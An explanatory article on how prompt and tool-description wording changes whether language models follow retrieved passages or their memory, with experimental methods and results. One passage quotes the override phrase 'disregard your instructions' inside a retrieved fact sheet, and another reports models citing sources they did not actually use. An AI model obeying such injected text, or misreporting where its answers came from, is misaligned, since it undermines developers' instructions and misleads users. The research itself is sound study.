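# How prompt wording and tool descriptions affect whether language models rely on retrieved sources

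## What does a language model see when it answers from retrieved text?

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. It can draw an answer from its parameters, which are the numbers set by training, or from retrieved context. Its parametric knowledge, or memory, is what it can answer from its parameters alone. Retrieved context is text, such as a passage or a search result, that software fetches from outside the model and places in its input. Developers add retrieved context because memory has gaps and goes out of date. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that training never covered a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

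A language model reads retrieved text together with the developer's instructions, the user's question and often a description of the tool that fetched the text, all as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). This sequence is usually called the context. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history as parts of it. Rewording any one part can therefore change the answer, even if the retrieved passage stays the same.

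### One question, step by step

Take an invented case. A planetarium runs a chat assistant, and a visitor asks it how many moons Saturn has. The planetarium's developer has written a system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation: "Answer visitors' questions about astronomy. Keep answers short." The developer has also given the model a search tool, with this definition:

```json
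{
  "name": "search_archive",
  "description": "Searches the planetarium's fact sheets and press releases. Use it for questions about planets, moons and space missions. Returns up to three short passages with their dates.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A few search words, e.g. Mars atmosphere"
      }
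    },
    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Define tools* also calls for a name, a description and an input schema. The description explains in ordinary language what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. The schema specifies what a call must contain, here a single string of search words. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences, including a note of what the tool does not return. Anthropic is giving advice about its own product and provides no figures to support it.

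All of this reaches the model as text. Anthropic's software merges the tool definitions and the developer's system prompt into one prompt, with the definitions first. In the format OpenAI (2025) describes for its gpt-oss models, each definition becomes something like a line of code, with the description above it as a comment. The model reads the developer's description in much the same way as it reads an instruction.

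The first input holds the system prompt, the tool definition and the visitor's question, but nothing from the archive. The model can now answer from memory or write a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its inputs, such as `{"query": "Saturn moons"}`. If it writes a call, it then stops. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer's application reads the request, performs the search and sends back the output, because a model never runs anything on its own. In the planetarium, this output, called the tool result, might be one line from a fact sheet, "Saturn has 274 known moons."

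The application now makes a second request. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, it contains the tool definition and the original prompt again, along with the model's call and the tool's output. The model therefore has both the search tool's description and the search results in its context when it writes its answer. With the gpt-oss models, OpenAI has developers also send back the model's reasoning from before the call. The model may answer at this point or call the tool again with other search words, and the loop runs until it writes an answer. The model still reads the tool's description and results when Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, as it does for some tools, including web search. In that case, several searches can happen before the developer's application receives anything.

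The format also marks who each piece of text comes from. OpenAI gives every message a role, and the gpt-oss models apply a ranking of roles when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, the model's own messages, and tool results last. (In this format, the developer message carries what most people call the system prompt.) The ranking gives the planetarium's model a reason not to obey a fact sheet that contains the words "disregard your instructions", but it does not determine whether the fact sheet's count of Saturn's moons is correct. Tool results may still be the best evidence in the input on a question of fact, even though they rank last for instructions.

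### What stays outside the input

The model in the planetarium has not seen the search program or the archive behind it. Anthropic states that Claude receives only the schema the developer supplies and the result the application returns. If the archive held a newer fact sheet that the search missed, nothing in the input would show it. *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) describes a related difficulty: a conventional search tool returns passages without their surrounding context, and a model cannot easily tell whether the collection lacks the answer or the query used the wrong words.

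Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP software kits. The server, a program on the tool's side, lists each tool with its name, description and input schema.

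When a language model uses a tool written by strangers, it reads the tool's description and has to assume that the code matches. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the "visibility gap" in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. They ran an automated checker on 19,200 pairs of description and code from 2,214 MCP servers and found 9.93% of the pairs inconsistent. This figure is an estimate because the checker relies on a language model's judgment. Overclaiming, where the description covers more than the code does, was especially common. In one of their illustrations, the description describes a search of local and cloud files, but the code searches only the local ones. A model that relies on such a description could treat an empty result as evidence that the file does not exist.

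### Passages that the model did not ask for

A system can also supply text without a tool call. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that Tang and colleagues trace to Lewis and colleagues. In its basic form, software splits a collection of documents into passages beforehand and indexes them. When a question comes in, a second program, the retriever, finds the passages that match it best, and the system places them in the prompt beside the question. With RAG, the planetarium's application would search the archive using the visitor's own words, and the model would receive the system prompt, the line about 274 moons and the question in a single input, without reading a tool description or making a call.

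People now use the term, confusingly, for both arrangements. Tang and colleagues separate them by who decides the control flow. The designer of a pipeline fixes in advance when retrieval happens, while an agent, which is a model that uses tools in a loop, chooses at run time whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026), which compares the two experimentally, lists as a weakness of the simplest pipeline that it retrieves even for queries that don't require it. If a visitor typed "thank you", the system would still fetch passages about planets. Some pipelines add a router, which decides whether a question should trigger retrieval. Other systems combine the two arrangements. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with certain project files already in its context and searches for the rest as it works.

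In a fixed pipeline, the passage is in the input whatever the prompt says, so an instruction can only change how the model uses it. With a search tool, the wording of the system prompt and tool description also affects whether the model retrieves the passage at all. Developers have been able to force a search call with a setting in the request, and OpenAI still documents that setting. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer tries this with the company's newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A developer using those models can either ask for a search in words, which doesn't guarantee one, or run the search beforehand and paste in the passages.

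### Skills, which load in stages

An agent skill further separates a description from the thing it describes. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents, for a particular kind of task. Anthropic devised the format and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published it as an open standard in December 2025. The central file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description.

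Skills load in three stages, and Anthropic's *Agent Skills* gives approximate token counts. At startup, only the name and description of each installed skill enter the system prompt, using about 100 tokens per skill. If the model matches a request to a description, it opens SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command, which adds the file's body to the context. The body should stay under 5,000 tokens. Any further files use no tokens until the model reads them. The model usually runs scripts without reading them, so only their output enters the context.

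Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its description mentions extracting text, filling in forms and merging files. When a user asks for the text of a PDF and a summary of it, the model reads SKILL.md, which points to a separate guide on forms. The model does not open that guide because the task involves no form, so the guide's contents are not in its input.

The model therefore has to decide whether to open a skill's folder from the short description alone. Destefanis (2026), in *Authoring Agent Skills*, compares the description to a software interface, except that a model selects a skill by matching text rather than by the fixed rule ordinary code uses to call a function, and its choice can vary from run to run. If a bad description leads the model to skip a file it needs, no error message appears. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*,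 examined 138,133 public skill files and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill. This figure comes from detectors that look for patterns in the text, so it does not directly measure how often models passed over skills they should have opened.

A skill's description summarises a document that the model has not read. The model could answer from the summary alone, and a user would have difficulty telling. This possibility arises less often with a bare search tool.

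### Three decisions that wording can affect

In the Saturn example, most of the model's training text might have given the number of moons as 146, while the fact sheet gives 274. This is a knowledge conflict, in which the retrieved context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers. Here the model's memory is out of date and the fact sheet is right. But the fact sheet could just as easily contain a misprint while the model remembers correctly, and the input would look much the same. An instruction to trust the archive helps in the first case but does harm in the second.

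What the visitor finally reads depends on three decisions, and different pieces of text bear on each.

When retrieval is optional, the model first has to decide whether to consult the source. The tool description and the system prompt both affect this decision, and OpenAI advises developers to state in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to. Researchers measure the decision with the call rate, the share of tasks in which the model calls a given tool at least once.

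Once a retrieved passage is in the model's context, the model may or may not follow it. A developer can address this with a source-priority instruction, such as "If the archive and your own knowledge disagree, use the archive." To measure how often models follow the passage, experimenters often plant a false answer in it and count how often the model gives that answer. The result is called the adoption rate when it covers all questions, and the override rate when it covers only those the model gets right without the passage. Whether the model follows a source is separate from whether it looks one up, as a sample program in OpenAI's guide shows. The program asks for a horoscope, and the instruction to respond only with one "generated by a tool" appears in the second request, after the tool has returned its result. The instruction can therefore influence what the model does with the output,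 but not whether it makes the first call.

When it answers, the model may name the fact sheet, mention that it found conflicting figures, or give only the number. Instructions about how to report sources can appear in the tool description. For example, the description of OpenAI's browser tool for the gpt-oss models prescribes a citation format and forbids quoting more than ten words directly from the tool's output.

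A model can make each of these decisions independently of the others. It can search the archive, read 274 and still write 146. It can write 274 without mentioning the archive, or write 146 from memory and attribute the number to an archive it never opened. An instruction to "always cite the archive" might change only the attribution. If the model had learned the figure of 274 in training, the visitor would receive the same correct sentence whether the model had relied on the fact sheet or ignored it.

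## How can an experiment tell which source an answer came from?

Experimenters can tell whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's training by altering the passage so that the two sources give different answers. If an altered fact sheet lists 391 moons and the model answers 391, the number almost certainly came from the fact sheet.

### The standard design

Most experiments of this kind follow roughly the same steps:

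1. Ask the model each question with no document in front of it. This is the no-context probe, and it sorts the questions into those the model knows and those it doesn't.
2. Prepare a passage for each question that supports a false answer, and another that supports the true one.
3. Give the model each question with its passage under one wording of the instructions, and record the answers.
4. Run the same questions and passages again with the same model, changing only the wording.
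5. Compare the two answers to each question, item by item.

Unless the model is also asked the question without the passage, a model that trusts the passage over its memory looks the same as one that has no memory of the answer. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found in *Memory vs. Context?* that some small models that appeared to follow false passages about book authors could not name any of those authors without the passages. Asking only once can also mislead, because the model may guess correctly. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked each question three times without a tool and counted it as known if at least two answers were correct. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) used a stricter test in *Task Matters*, requiring the model to give the same answer across several phrasings of the question and to reject the alternative, because models tend to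 agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

A control with an unrelated passage also helps. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that, in over 60% of cases, six models did not use an answer learned in training when a passage, even an irrelevant one, came before the question. Some correct answers that disappear after a false passage might therefore have disappeared after any passage.

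The second step is harder with search tools because the model chooses its own search words, so the experimenter can't write the passage in advance. Yang and colleagues first chose a false answer for each of 418 factual questions, then let the models search the live web and had another language model write the false answer into the search results.

### What experimenters count

When a question comes with a false passage, the model can give the false answer planted in the passage, give the true answer, make some other error, or decline to answer (abstain). The usual measures are ratios of these counts. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a source. With false passages, it gives the planted answer to 50 of the 100, including 24 of the 60 it answered correctly without a source.

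| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | planted answers ÷ questions with a false passage | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Override rate | planted answers on known questions ÷ known questions | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |
| True-passage accuracy | correct answers ÷ questions with a true passage | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ questions with a given kind of passage | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |

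The model gives the other 26 planted answers on the 40 questions it doesn't know, a rate of 65%. The adoption rate therefore averages over questions the model knows and questions it doesn't, and it would rise if the experimenter chose more obscure questions. The override rate is better evidence that a passage displaced a correct answer the model could have given. In the web-search experiment by Yang and colleagues, 14 models adopted plausible false answers 68.0% of the time on average, and the override rate was 56.4%.

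Yang and colleagues calculate the adoption rate only from trials in which the false answer appeared in a tool result. This excludes any model that never searched, so that model's call rate has to be reported separately.

A low adoption rate does not by itself show that a model handles sources well. A model that ignored every passage would score zero, as would one that always abstained. Both would also have low accuracy when given true passages, at least on questions they didn't already know the answer to.

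Other researchers use different names for similar measures. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), for example, defines a "misleading rate" for answers that change from correct to incorrect when the model is given a false passage, a "distraction rate" for the same change with an irrelevant passage, and a "correction rate" for incorrect answers that a passage corrects. The misleading rate is similar to the override rate, but it also includes errors unrelated to the planted answer.

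### Comparing two wordings

Suppose the experimenter adds the sentence "Treat the passage as your main source" and runs the same 100 questions again. On 18 questions the model switches to the planted answer, and on 6 it switches away from it. The change in adoption, in percentage points, is

change = 100 × (b − c) ÷ N

where b is the number of switches into adoption, c is the number of switches out of it, and N is the number of questions. Here it comes to 100 × (18 − 6) ÷ 100 = 12 points, so adoption rises from 50% to 62%. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, use this formula to compare prompts that ask for checking with prompts that don't.

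Looking at b and c separately is useful because a rise of 12 points could also come from 44 switches in and 32 switches out. The model's answers would then be unstable, and the added sentence might have had very little effect.

McNemar's test, from 1947, quantifies this intuition. It discards every question on which the model behaved the same way both times. If the wording made no difference, each remaining switch would be equally likely to go in either direction. With 24 switches, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would then occur about 2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For the split of 44 to 32, the figure is roughly 20%.

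A test designed for two separate samples would be wrong here because both rates are measured on the same questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain that such rates are not independent, and that treating them as independent can badly overstate the uncertainty. In the invented example, a two-sample test would put the probability of getting so large a change by chance at about 9% instead of 2%. Kübler and colleagues developed their version of the paired test to detect whether compressing a model had damaged it, but the arithmetic is the same for a change of wording.

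A model's answer can switch between runs even when the prompt hasn't changed. Temperature zero should make the output repeatable, but rounding errors can still lead to different answers on different hardware or in different batches of requests. A handful of examples in which the answer switched under a new prompt is therefore weak evidence that the prompt caused the switch. McNemar's test allows for random switching, since noise should produce switches in both directions, but it can't show that another phrasing of the same instruction would have the same effect.

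### Following a passage is not always an error

An answer is faithful to its context if the context supports it, and factually correct if it is true. If the fact sheet misprints a number, a model can be faithful by repeating the misprint or correct by giving the true number from memory, but not both. The instruction determines which answer should be scored as right. For example, if a historian asks what a medieval chronicle claims about a battle, the model should report the chronicle's figures even if they are absurd.

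Sun and colleagues built an experiment around this point. They first established what each model believed, then prepared passages that agreed with the belief or contradicted it, and used the same material under different instructions. One instruction told the model to answer only from the passage, another to answer only from its own knowledge, and another to report both views. The same answer could therefore be right under one instruction and wrong under another. (The target in the memory-only task was the model's own earlier answer, so that score measures consistency with memory more than truth.)

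The models had trouble both ignoring the passage and relying on it alone. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory and 33.7% if the passage made a plausible contrary claim. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with it. So the instruction determines which answer counts as correct, but it doesn't fully control which source the model uses.

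An adoption rate of 90% is a success if the experimenter told the model to rely on the passage and is studying obedience, but a failure if the experimenter wants true answers. Two papers can therefore report nearly the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions, and a reader has to check the prompt to see why.

### When memory and passage agree

Planted answers let an experiment tell the sources apart because they make the retrieved document disagree with what the model learned in training. In ordinary use, the two may well overlap, and the model would then give the same answer from either source.

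A model can write an answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to support it, so a correct citation doesn't show where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and estimate that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness in this sense. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and got a much lower figure, roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The measured rate evidently depends a good deal on the method. Khan and Bhuyan also found that training search agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate.

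Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked inside the model instead. They ran nine open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each on 250 short Wikipedia passages. Half of the passages were old enough to have probably been in the training data, and half were too recent. Each model generated text once with the passage in its input and once without it. At selected layers of the network, Yu and colleagues took the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) under both conditions and computed

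shift = (state with passage − state without passage) · v

where v is the direction along which these differences vary most. This gives one number per layer, indicating how far the passage moved the model's state along that direction. A simple classifier then used the numbers, along with some measures of the output, to guess whether the passage had been in the training data.

The classifier's AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen seen passage above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5. Standard methods that use only the probability the model assigns to the passage's text scored between 0.55 and 0.60. Removing the classifier's measures of the output, leaving only the internal ones, made almost no difference.

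This signal is real, but it falls short of showing which source an answer came from. The classifier detects whether a passage was probably in the training data, and a model can still read a passage that it has memorised. Yu and colleagues state that the method doesn't certify the source of any single answer. The classifier might also be partly detecting newer material, because the seen passages date from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018. Matching the passages by topic changed the scores only slightly, which counts against the simplest version of this worry, but the method fell to chance on another dataset, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues attribute that result to the way MIMIR was divided.

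The CoPE framework, which Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Lost-in-the-Later*, needs only the model's output. Software breaks an answer into atomic statements, meaning statements that express a single fact. A second model estimates whether the context entails each one, that is, whether the statement must be true if the context is. Statements that score above 0.7 count as contextual knowledge and all others as parametric knowledge. The score is

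CK = 100 × (statements the context entails) ÷ (all statements in the answer)

If the planetarium's model wrote that Saturn has 274 moons and that Titan is the largest, but the fact sheet gave only the number of moons, CK would be 50.

Tao and colleagues gave six models up to 50 sentences from Wikipedia articles in English, Spanish or Danish and asked them to write about the topic. In English, CK levelled off at around 70 to 75 for most models, but the two reasoning models, o3 and Qwen 3 235B, reached only about 55. All the models drew more on the beginning of the context than on the end, and statements that the context didn't support tended to come late in the answer.

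CoPE classifies statements by whether the context supports them, which doesn't always show where they came from. If the context states that Paris is the capital of France, CoPE would attribute that statement to the context even if the model wrote it from memory. It would also attribute a sound inference from the context to memory if the entailment model missed it. The study's best evidence about the source comes from a smaller test, in which Tao and colleagues swapped names and places in the context to make every sentence false. CK fell from 72.1 to 69.4 for GPT-4o and from 76.3 to 65.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models still reproduced most of what they read when it was false, which suggests that much of their agreement with true contexts also came from reading. This conclusion again depends on making the context disagree with memory.

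### Threats to validity

Researchers often use a language model to judge whether each answer matches the planted one, but the grader's own knowledge can conflict with the planted answer too. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as graders by replacing the reference answer with a false one and checking whether the grader still marked by the reference. On science questions with a randomly substituted reference, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The graders were especially prone to rejecting answers that matched the false reference. In an adoption experiment, that error would make models look more resistant to false passages than they are. The choice of grader matters a great deal, since GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any comparison.

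Sun and colleagues ran into the same problem when they used GPT-4o as a grader. It gave no credit to an answer that correctly repeated a passage's advice to treat a toothache with sandpaper. They switched to multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks. Yang and colleagues kept a model as the grader but compared its grades with human labels on 200 search answers, and the two agreed 98.5% of the time. Without such a check, a small difference between two prompts' results is hard to interpret.

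The planted answer can also distort the result. In the search experiment by Yang and colleagues, models adopted plausible false answers 68.0% of the time, fictitious or implausible ones 36.9% of the time, and unrelated ones, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, only 12.6% of the time. A low adoption rate may just mean that the planted answer was unconvincing. But some of the plausible answers had once been true, such as Olaf Scholz for the chancellor, and a model with old training data might give that name without reading anything. The override rate mostly avoids this problem because it covers only questions the model has already answered correctly by itself.

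Many experiments insert every question into the same template, a fixed form of words. This is risky because Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing the template shifted one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. An experimenter who compares "trust the passage" with "check the passage" using only one phrasing of each may be measuring the effect of the specific wording rather than the difference between the two instructions.

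Models available over the internet can also change without notice. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) ran one condition twice on Claude Opus 5, four days apart, and adoption of a false code fell from 14 of 24 trials to 7 of 24. With so few trials, chance could explain much of the drop, but Bronder could identify the model only by its public name and couldn't rule out a change on the provider's side. Running all the wordings in the same period, in mixed order, is safer. The choice of comparison condition also matters. Bronder reached a different conclusion after replacing a weak comparison condition with a stronger one.

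### Planted conflicts and real search results

Even a well-run experiment with planted answers studies a situation that the experimenter created. In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters by comparing two popular synthetic datasets, CounterFact and ConflictQA, with their own dataset, DRUID. DRUID contains 1,329 claims from fact-checking websites and 5,490 pieces of evidence retrieved through Google and Bing, which people labelled according to whether they supported or refuted the claim.

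About half of the real evidence in DRUID took no clear position or was insufficient to decide the claim, whereas synthetic passages always contain an answer. Real evidence also conflicted with the model's memory less often. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID contradicted the answer the model gave without evidence, compared with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact and 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA. The DRUID rate is still high, but everyday questions may well produce fewer conflicts because fact-checkers pick claims that people dispute.

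Hagström and colleagues devised a score called ACU to compare how models used the evidence. The model judges a claim "True", "False" or "None", and the score measures how the evidence changes the probability of each word. Each rise or fall is divided by the largest rise or fall possible for that word. ACU is the average of these fractions, counting changes in the direction the evidence points as positive and changes against it as negative. Suppose supporting evidence moves "True" from 0.4 to 0.7, "False" from 0.4 to 0.2 and "None" from 0.2 to 0.1. Each has moved half of the possible distance in the right direction, so ACU is 0.5. Unlike an adoption rate, ACU can detect a passage's influence even when the final answer stays the same, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

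On the synthetic datasets, the models made strong use of supporting evidence but often moved away from refuting evidence, which gave negative scores. On DRUID they made less use of supporting evidence and rarely moved against the evidence. Synthetic tests therefore exaggerated both how readily the models accept evidence and how much they resist it, and no simple correction can convert an adoption rate measured on synthetic data into a real-world one. Features that seemed to matter in synthetic data also lost most of their predictive value on DRUID. In ConflictQA, for instance, models made more use of supporting evidence that shared more words with the claim, but in DRUID this relationship was weak.

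Hagström and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, on a single task, so the size of the gap for current models is unknown. Planted conflicts are still the clearest way to show that wording can change which source a model follows. How often wording has this effect in a working system depends on how often searches return a clear answer that contradicts the model's memory.

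## How far can the wording of a prompt move a model between memory and a passage?

A few words in a prompt can move a model from almost always repeating a false claim in a passage to almost always ignoring it, even when those words don't mention the passage.

### Wording that names no source

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The researchers paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which produced 47,299 prompts. They also used smaller sets about athletes' sports, book authors, company founders, company headquarters and official languages.

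To test the effect of wording, Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement and changed only the text after it. In one version a question followed, with "A:" to prompt an answer. In the other four, the model had to finish a sentence:

- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

Over 2,000 prompts about capitals, Qwen3-14B never gave the true capital in the question-and-answer version. It gave the true capital 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with the "Of course" sentence, and 71.0% of the time with the plain unfinished sentence. The 95-point swing is the largest among the 31 models, but Qwen3-32B came close, going from 2.1% to 95.2%. In the Pythia family the swing grew with size, from 22.6 points for the smallest model to 89.8 for the largest. The old GPT-2 models moved by only 7 to 16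 points. (The abstract of the paper gives a maximum of 80 points, a figure that comes from a narrower test on Pythia alone.)

Missing knowledge can't explain these swings, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name 85% or more of the capitals when the prompt contained no false statement. The same is not true of book authors and company founders, which many of the small models could not name.

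None of the five wordings includes an instruction about what to trust. One plausible explanation for their effect is that "Of course" usually introduces common knowledge, while "I learned that" introduces something new, and a model trained to continue text picks up on the difference. Fouilhé and colleagues leave open which features of the language are responsible. They gave every model raw text to continue, without the chat format that assistants normally use, and limited answers to ten tokens, so the effect could be a good deal smaller in a deployed assistant.

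Post-training, the further training that turns a text-completing model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, it made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer 12.7 points less often and the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 give it 20.9 points more often. On book authors, the two 8-billion-parameter models moved about 60 points in opposite directions. These comparisons all used one question template, so another template might well have changed the results too.

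Irrelevant text can also change how often a model repeats a false statement from the prompt. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B went from giving the false capital 29% of the time to 93%. The same prose lowered the rate by 28.2 points for Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 points for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. By contrast, replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated it made false answers more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. When an experimenter inserts a long instruction between the passage and the question, some of the measured effect may therefore come from the added length.

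Writing the false statement twice led every Pythia model to give false answers between 85% and 97% of the time. Changing it to say that the capital "is not London" moved the largest Pythia model 42 points towards the true capital but hardly affected the smallest, which was apparently copying the city's name regardless of the sentence around it.

In an earlier study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 points. Models remained sensitive to formatting even when they were larger, saw more examples or had instruction training. The formats that suited one model were only weakly related to those that suited another, so ranking models by their results on a single prompt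 may be unreliable. The study measured accuracy on ordinary tasks, with no conflict between memory and a passage.

### Instructions that name the source

A developer who wants answers from a document will normally ask for them directly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measured how much this helped GPT-3.5. They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer with another name, and kept only the questions that the model could answer by itself. Their score, the memorisation ratio, is

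memorisation ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

so a model that always followed the passage would score zero. It omits trials in which the model gave some third answer.

| Prompt | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|
| Passage and question only | 35.2% |
| Adds "based on the given text" to the question | 16.6% |
| Presents the passage as Bob's words and asks for Bob's opinion | 11.0% |
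| Bob's opinion plus an instruction | 9.1% |
| The same, plus worked examples with altered passages | 3.0% |

The worked examples paired altered passages with answers that followed them. Examples with unaltered passages had the opposite effect, raising the ratio for the plain prompt from 35.2% to 53.3%. Those passages agreed with the facts, so the examples gave the model no reason to prefer the passage over memory.

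Asking for Bob's opinion works partly because it changes the question. If Bob says that Taiwan fought the United States in 1917, "Taiwan" is the correct answer when the model is asked what Bob thinks, and its memory of the war no longer contradicts that answer. This helps with extracting claims from a document, but not with finding out what happened.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, by independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, reports a similar comparison on recent models. Five models answered 100 questions under two prompts, and each question came with the same one-sentence false document both times. One prompt began "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" and ruled out prior knowledge. The other asked for an answer from the model's own knowledge, warned that the document might contain errors, and added "Use your own knowledge, not the document."

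The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer. The last three columns split the "own knowledge" results by how well known the subject of the question was, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

| Model | Document only | Own knowledge | Little-known | Middling | Well-known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 0% |
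| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% | 76.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% |

The overall "own knowledge" rates are higher than the three groups would suggest, apparently because the overall rates exclude trials in which the model gave neither the document's answer nor the remembered one. Over all 100 questions, the rates are about 5%, 5%, 6%, 41% and 63%, in the order of the table. The gap between the two sets of rates implies that Gemini gave neither answer about half the time and Claude about a third of the time. So the instruction kept these models from giving the false document's answer, but they often didn't give the remembered one either. This is not very surprising, since the five models answered only 40% to 62% of a larger set of 450 such questions correctly with no document present.

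Switching from one instruction to the other still has a very large effect on three of the models and a substantial one on Llama and DeepSeek. But the second prompt also warns of errors, so the effect isn't purely due to naming a source. That warning might make a model suspicious by itself, as might a request to check the passage.

The documents were also easy to reject. Each was a single sentence containing a randomly chosen name of the right kind, and some were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. GPT-5.2 often failed to ignore the more plausible contrary passages that Sun and colleagues took from existing collections of conflicting evidence, though the contrary answer also appeared among the multiple-choice options. An instruction to use memory probably works much less well against passages like these than against one invented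 sentence.

How well known a fact is clearly matters for Llama and DeepSeek. DeepSeek gave the false answer on 26 of the 34 little-known questions and 13 of the 33 well-known ones. The apparent trend for the three closed models rests on a difference between four questions and one or none, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

### When the model has already given its own answer

Jeripity Venkata used the larger set of 450 questions to test whether a model holds on to an answer it has already given. In the simplest condition, the false sentence came just before the question. In another, the prompt began with "You said" and the answer the model had given without a document. In the last, the model's earlier answer appeared as its own message in a two-turn conversation, and the user then presented the false sentence and asked again. The figures are the share of questions on which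 the model gave the false answer.

| Model | False sentence alone | Told what it said | Own answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |

Jeripity Venkata's explanation is based on who each message comes from. The words "You said" reach the model in the user's message, so they are a user's report that may or may not be accurate. In the two-turn version, the answer is labeled as the model's own output, so the false sentence contradicts something the model actually stated. The conversation format marks this difference, and it makes sense that models trained on conversations would respond to it.

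The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, though. The two-turn prompt also contained the words "New source disagrees", which the one-turn prompt lacked. A model may become more careful when the user points out a disagreement, wherever its earlier answer appears. Adding the same words to the one-turn prompt would have separated the two explanations.

The effect also varies between models. Llama resisted slightly less in two turns than in one, and Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek had the largest drop, but in the two-turn version it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, so part of its drop comes from hedging.

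When resistance increased, it was mostly on familiar subjects. Over two turns, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer on 94.6% of little-known questions and 71.0% of well-known ones, and Claude's figures were almost the same. When GPT-5.5 only read a report of its earlier answer, the rate was around 99% for both groups. With about 150 questions in each group, this is much stronger evidence that familiarity matters than the 100-question experiment.

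Many of the answers the models kept were wrong to begin with, so these figures are not override rates. Only Llama was clearly more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one. In the "You said" version, it gave up 83.0% of its wrong answers and 56.6% of its correct ones.

A chat assistant that answers from memory and searches only after the user objects is roughly in the two-turn situation. An assistant that searches before answering is closer to the simplest condition, in which nearly every model accepted the false sentence.

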